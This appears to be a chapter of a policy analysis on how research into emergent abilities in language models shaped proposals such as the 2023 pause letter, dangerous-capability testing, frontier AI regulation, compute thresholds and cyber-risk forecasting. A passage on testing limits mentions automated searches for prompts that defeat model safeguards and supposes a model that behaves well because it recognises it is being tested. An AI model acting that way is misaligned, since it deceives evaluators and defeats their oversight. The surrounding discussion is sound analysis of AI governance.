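Governments and AI companies have to decide what to require of a new model before they know what it can do. From 2022, several proposals for such rules cited emergent abilities as a reason for caution. Most of these proposals would still make sense if the metric critique were entirely right, because they are mainly about testing models, and even an ability that improves smoothly has to be measured. The dispute matters more for deciding whether to pause AI training generally and how often developers should test their models.

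### Five proposals from 2022

Ganguli and colleagues ended their 2022 paper with five proposals. The first was to give academics and governments more computing power, because private companies trained most of the largest models and outsiders were poorly placed to study them. Training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build, so public science could afford much larger models. Ganguli and colleagues suggested national research clouds to give academics free or subsidised computing.

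Their second proposal was to improve red-teaming by having developers publish their methods and pay prizes to outsiders who found repeatable ways to break a system. The third was to experiment with new forms of governance, such as company board members who represent civil society, or outside bodies that can publicly censure a developer. Governments could later turn the best voluntary practices into law. The fourth was to build better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for unknown abilities instead of repeating a fixed test.

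The fifth proposal was to study systematically how often abrupt jumps occur, on what kinds of task, why they happen, and whether there are warning signs. Wei and colleagues soon began to address the first two questions, and later research on rare successes and fine-tuning found some warning signs.

Only this last proposal depends on abrupt jumps. The others also follow from the fact that people can ask a language model for anything. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic, so the game gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities, whether or not those had appeared suddenly.

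### The call for a pause

The best-known policy document to mention emergence is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. By 5 May, it had 27,565 signatures, including that of Soares, who had described the sharp left turn the year before.

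The letter called the pause a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". It did not define "emergent", which could mean that an ability appears suddenly or only that nobody trained the model for it. Its notes list books and papers on the risks of AI but cite neither Ganguli's paper nor Wei's. Its main complaints were that companies were racing each other and that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control the systems they were building. The phrase "emergent capabilities" shows that the idea of emergence had spread, but not that the 2022 findings led the institute to call for a pause.

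Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) how people might decide which models were "more powerful than GPT-4". It called total training compute a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that the pause could cover training runs above some threshold. As Ganguli's group had argued, general ability can track compute fairly well even if nobody knows which particular skills the next model will gain, so using this proxy is consistent with calling the models unpredictable.

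The metric critique came out about five weeks after the letter. Stanford HAI's article on the critique suggested that people could perhaps set aside the letter's worry about unpredictable models. But under the letter's proposal, laboratories would spend the pause writing safety protocols and arranging independent audits. A smoother curve for GPT-3's arithmetic is not evidence that such protocols and audits already existed or were unnecessary.

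### Tests for extreme risks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) used the 2022 research more directly. The 21 researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and other organisations, proposed testing models for abilities that could cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They cited Ganguli's group for the claim that AI systems tend to show new, hard-to-forecast abilities, and Wei's group for the claim that developers often fail to foresee them. They concluded that a company could unintentionally train a model skilled at deception, hacking or weapons design.

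They recommended testing at each stage of a model's development.

1. Before a large training run, test weaker models and try to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
2. During the run, test the model at regular intervals.
3. Before release, test it again, perhaps for a minimum period set by regulators, and give outside researchers access.
4. Release it gradually, and keep testing as people find new uses for it.

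If the results are worrying, the developer can delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model instead.

Emergence makes the first of these steps less reliable, because an ability that appears only at greater scale is hard to forecast from smaller models. Shevlane and colleagues listed emergence among the limitations of their approach. The 2022 findings are therefore a reason to test the large model itself and rely less on tests of its predecessors.

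The researchers also wanted tests that range widely in difficulty and, where possible, produce a numerical score, so that people can see a model approaching a dangerous level. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly advised forecasters to use metrics that register partial progress. For instance, a cyberattack might require a model to find a flaw in a system, write code that exploits it and avoid detection. If the model manages the first two but not the third, a test that counts only successful attacks gives it zero. Scoring each step separately would show that it failed only at avoiding detection.

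Christiano, the best-known defender of the continuity view, co-wrote the paper, which used emergent abilities as a reason for testing. This is consistent with his position, because if slightly weaker systems come before every dangerous one, they give a useful warning only if somebody examines them.

### The "unexpected capabilities problem"

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that voluntary measures were unlikely to be enough. They wanted governments to regulate "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They suggested safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and possibly licences.

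"Frontier AI Regulation" began its case with the "unexpected capabilities problem", which is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. The paper reproduced a chart from Wei's survey and stated that specific abilities can improve quite suddenly even though overall performance improves smoothly. It said this was debated, cited the critique that the sudden jumps come from the choice of metric beside the chart, and answered that critique in an appendix.

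Anderljung and colleagues gave two replies, both of which Wei had also made. First, all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People care how often a self-driving car crashes, for example, and a near miss doesn't count as a crash. Second, nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict the outcome of interest. Suppose that, when asked for 12 × 10, one model divides instead of multiplying and answers 1.2, while another guesses 118. The second answer is numerically closer to 120, but the first model got everything right except the operation. A forecaster who gives partial credit for closeness would rank the models differently from one who gives it for correct steps, and the two could make different forecasts about the next model.

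They concluded only that the critique did not "comprehensively" disprove emergence, which is fair. Their reply is weaker as an account of the evidence, because it doesn't discuss the rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic, which suggested that the small models had been improving all along. They also called for more research on predicting abilities, which they said would help governments direct their rules at the right models.

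The problem they described has other causes that would remain even if every scaling curve were smooth. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after its release. GPT-3, for instance, had been out for many months when researchers showed how much chain-of-thought prompting could improve its results. A customer can fine-tune a model on specialised data or connect it to a search engine, and either change can give it abilities the developer never tested. Sudden gains with scale are therefore only one part of the argument for regulation.

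### Emergence in government

Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record a discussion of risks from unpredictable "leaps" in ability as developers rapidly scale up their models. This is very close to Wei's idea of emergence, although the summary cites no research for it. The chair, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the pause letter, reported that current systems were far beyond what many people had predicted a few years earlier and that further surprises were very likely. He also gave a reason unrelated to scaling curves, which was that models would be able to connect to other systems in too many ways for anyone to anticipate the results.

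In October, UK government officials prepared a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, for the summit. The experts who commented on it included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter. The government said the paper did not represent its policy, so the paper is weak evidence that any view of emergence shaped British rules.

The metric critique reached Congress. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in a 2024 explainer that the House science committee had described Wei's survey as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". That is a much stronger claim than any Schaeffer and colleagues made in the published version of the critique, and the committee overlooked the survey's own warning about all-or-nothing metrics.

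There are few other examples of people using the critique to oppose particular policies in 2023 and 2024. HAI's article comes closest to using it against the pause, and Ng used it to reassure people more generally about AI's dangers. No prominent policy document from those years seems to cite it as a reason to reject compute thresholds. Those who wanted stricter rules cited emergence much more often than their opponents cited the critique.

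### What CSET told policymakers

CSET's explainer was more balanced than either the pause letter or the committee. It said that smooth metrics had helped people predict what models would do. It also made the same objection as Gwern, that the smooth metrics came after the jumps, and added that such metrics are hard to devise for complex tasks. At one point it overstated the critique by saying that the researchers had directly predicted the sudden changes in arithmetic performance, when they had made no forecast.

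CSET used an experiment by the research organisation RAND to show how much harder the problem is outside arithmetic. RAND had groups of researchers plan attacks with biological weapons, some with a language model and some without. Devising and scoring the plans took hundreds of hours, and the model did not seem to help. To forecast when a future model would help, researchers would need a simple measure that rises steadily beforehand and tracks the quality of whole plans. Edit distance does this for sums, but there is no obvious equivalent for attack plans.

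Human forecasters also had a mixed record. Steinhardt organised forecasting competitions on AI benchmarks. In 2021, the forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their forecasts the following year were much more accurate. This is encouraging, but the questions concerned benchmark scores, and CSET noted that predicting what a score will mean in the world may be even harder.

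### Why test an ability that is predictable?

If hacking skill appears at a scale nobody can predict, developers have to test each new model for it. Even if the skill improves smoothly and predictably, they still have to test small models to draw the curve and then test the large one to check the forecast, as OpenAI had to do for GPT-4's coding score.

Testing would be unnecessary only if developers could predict dangerous abilities from training compute alone, and nobody on either side of the dispute showed that this was possible. Even Barnett, who welcomed the critique, wanted more benchmarks.

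The dispute affects how much testing is worthwhile. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half the tasks in a hacking test, and a reliable method forecasts that the next model will complete 5 per cent, give or take 3 points. A brief check would then be enough. If the forecast could easily be wrong by 50 points, the developer would need a thorough test even of a model it expected to be harmless. A thorough test can take much longer than a brief check. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out the trials on biological weapons.

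Tests also have limits under either view of emergence. They can show that a model has an ability but rarely that it lacks one. If a human tester fails to find a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, an automated search may still find one. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Shevlane and colleagues warned that trusting test results too much could lead companies to release dangerous models.

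### Policies that depend on the dispute

The table compares what several policies require under two assumptions about dangerous abilities.

| Policy | If developers can forecast the ability from weaker models | If they learn of it only by testing the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Checks the forecast | Discovers the ability |
| Testing during training | Can concentrate on the scales where the forecast shows danger | Has to be frequent throughout |
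| General pause on larger models | Hard to justify until forecasts approach a dangerous level | Easier to justify, because any larger model might be dangerous |
| Pause after a failed test | Can begin before a dangerous model exists | Begins only once the model exists |
| Compute threshold for regulation | Can sit a little below the expected danger | Has to sit near the largest models already known to be safe |

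The case for a general pause depends most on the dispute over whether new abilities can be predicted. The Future of Life Institute wanted to stop every training run beyond GPT-4's level, whatever tests of existing models showed. This makes sense if the next model could have almost any ability. If developers can forecast dangerous abilities, they could keep training until they forecast one. Even if abilities are unpredictable, six months without training wouldn't reveal what the next model could do, so the benefit would have to come from safety work people did in the meantime.

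*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a narrower scheme, in which developers pause when tests find dangerous abilities and resume only after they have put safeguards in place and met certain safety thresholds. Developers who disagree about emergence could still accept this rule in advance. But it works less well if abilities arrive abruptly, because a model that goes from harmless to dangerous within one training run already exists when it fails the test. The developer can still decide not to release it, but Anderljung and colleagues noted that models can be stolen before release.

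The narrower the range of compute over which an ability appears, the more often developers need to test for it. Some early company safety policies set test intervals by growth in compute. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition took place across a 13.5-fold gap in compute. Building and testing a model at each fourfold increase would add one result within that gap, and doing so at each doubling would add three. Even one extra result would probably reveal a steady climb across the gap, but neither schedule would catch the rise partway if it all happened between two neighbouring tests. Fourfold intervals also leave little margin for the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues, which at best gave warning about four times ahead in compute.

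Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers of frontier models might also have to avoid large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. This policy addresses Wei's argument that companies don't train models at enough intermediate sizes to see an ability improve gradually. If abilities improved steeply but not instantly, smaller steps would give developers several warnings instead of one surprise. The policy would be less useful if developers could already forecast abilities across a hundredfold increase, and it would fail if an ability appeared all at once.

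### Where to set a compute threshold

Compute thresholds make sense if training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. It has to be informative enough to justify regulating the models that used the most, but if it predicted each model's abilities exactly, regulators could skip the tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes this middle position, describing performance as tracking compute with occasional surprising leaps. On this view, a threshold is a way to select which models people should test for danger.

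Neither the emergence findings nor the critique of them specifies a compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP as one option, which they estimated would cost a developer about $100 million or more in computing, but they were not confident enough to recommend any particular definition. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP to mark the "unknown frontier" beyond which nobody knows how capable or safe a model will be. Neither figure comes from a scaling curve for a dangerous ability.

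The two groups also expected their thresholds to move in opposite directions. The Centre for Future Generations would raise its threshold as models above it turned out to be safe, while Anderljung's group suggested lowering theirs over time to allow for better training methods. Both adjustments are reasonable, and a regulator might have to make them at once.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless and some trained with little may be dangerous. This is a more serious problem for thresholds than the metric critique, because even a regulator who knew exactly how much training compute it took for an ability to emerge in 2023 could have the wrong figure by 2025.

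### Did people see cyber ability coming?

Hacking is a good test of the claim that people will anticipate dangerous abilities. Steinhardt warned about it in 2021, and Shevlane's group put it first on their list of nine dangerous abilities in 2023. Hacking is also easier to measure than most dangerous abilities, because testers can check whether a model has broken into a system.

In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded both trends.

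The two estimates differ enough to disrupt a government's plans. Suppose models can complete tasks that take a human expert one hour, and a government wants to strengthen its defences before they can complete eight-hour tasks. That is three doublings, so the government would have two years under the first estimate but only about 14 months under the second. It would have even less time if models improved faster than the second estimate.

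People could see that models were getting better at hacking, which supports the hope that measurement gives warning of danger. But models reached given levels of ability sooner than forecast, which is the more dangerous kind of error. This record doesn't settle whether cyber ability is emergent in Wei's sense, because the institute tracked models by date and not by scale. Two models above a trend line are also too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise at a faster rate.

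OpenAI's own classifications also changed quickly. Its safety framework ranks dangerous cyber abilities, with "Critical" above "High". The company declared that one model had reached High in February 2026 and that another had reached Critical in September. The first declaration was a precaution, so that model may not have been at the High level. If it wasn't, models went from High to Critical in less than seven months.

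Cyber ability alone can't test claims as broad as HAI's, that general AI will be foreseeable, or Ng's, that people will have plenty of time. Still, the record suggests that people may foresee a danger and not have enough time to respond. Seven months is long enough for a company to restrict access to a model, but short for a government that has to pass a law. Researchers also needed more than seven months to develop and run the trials on GPT-4 and biological weapons.
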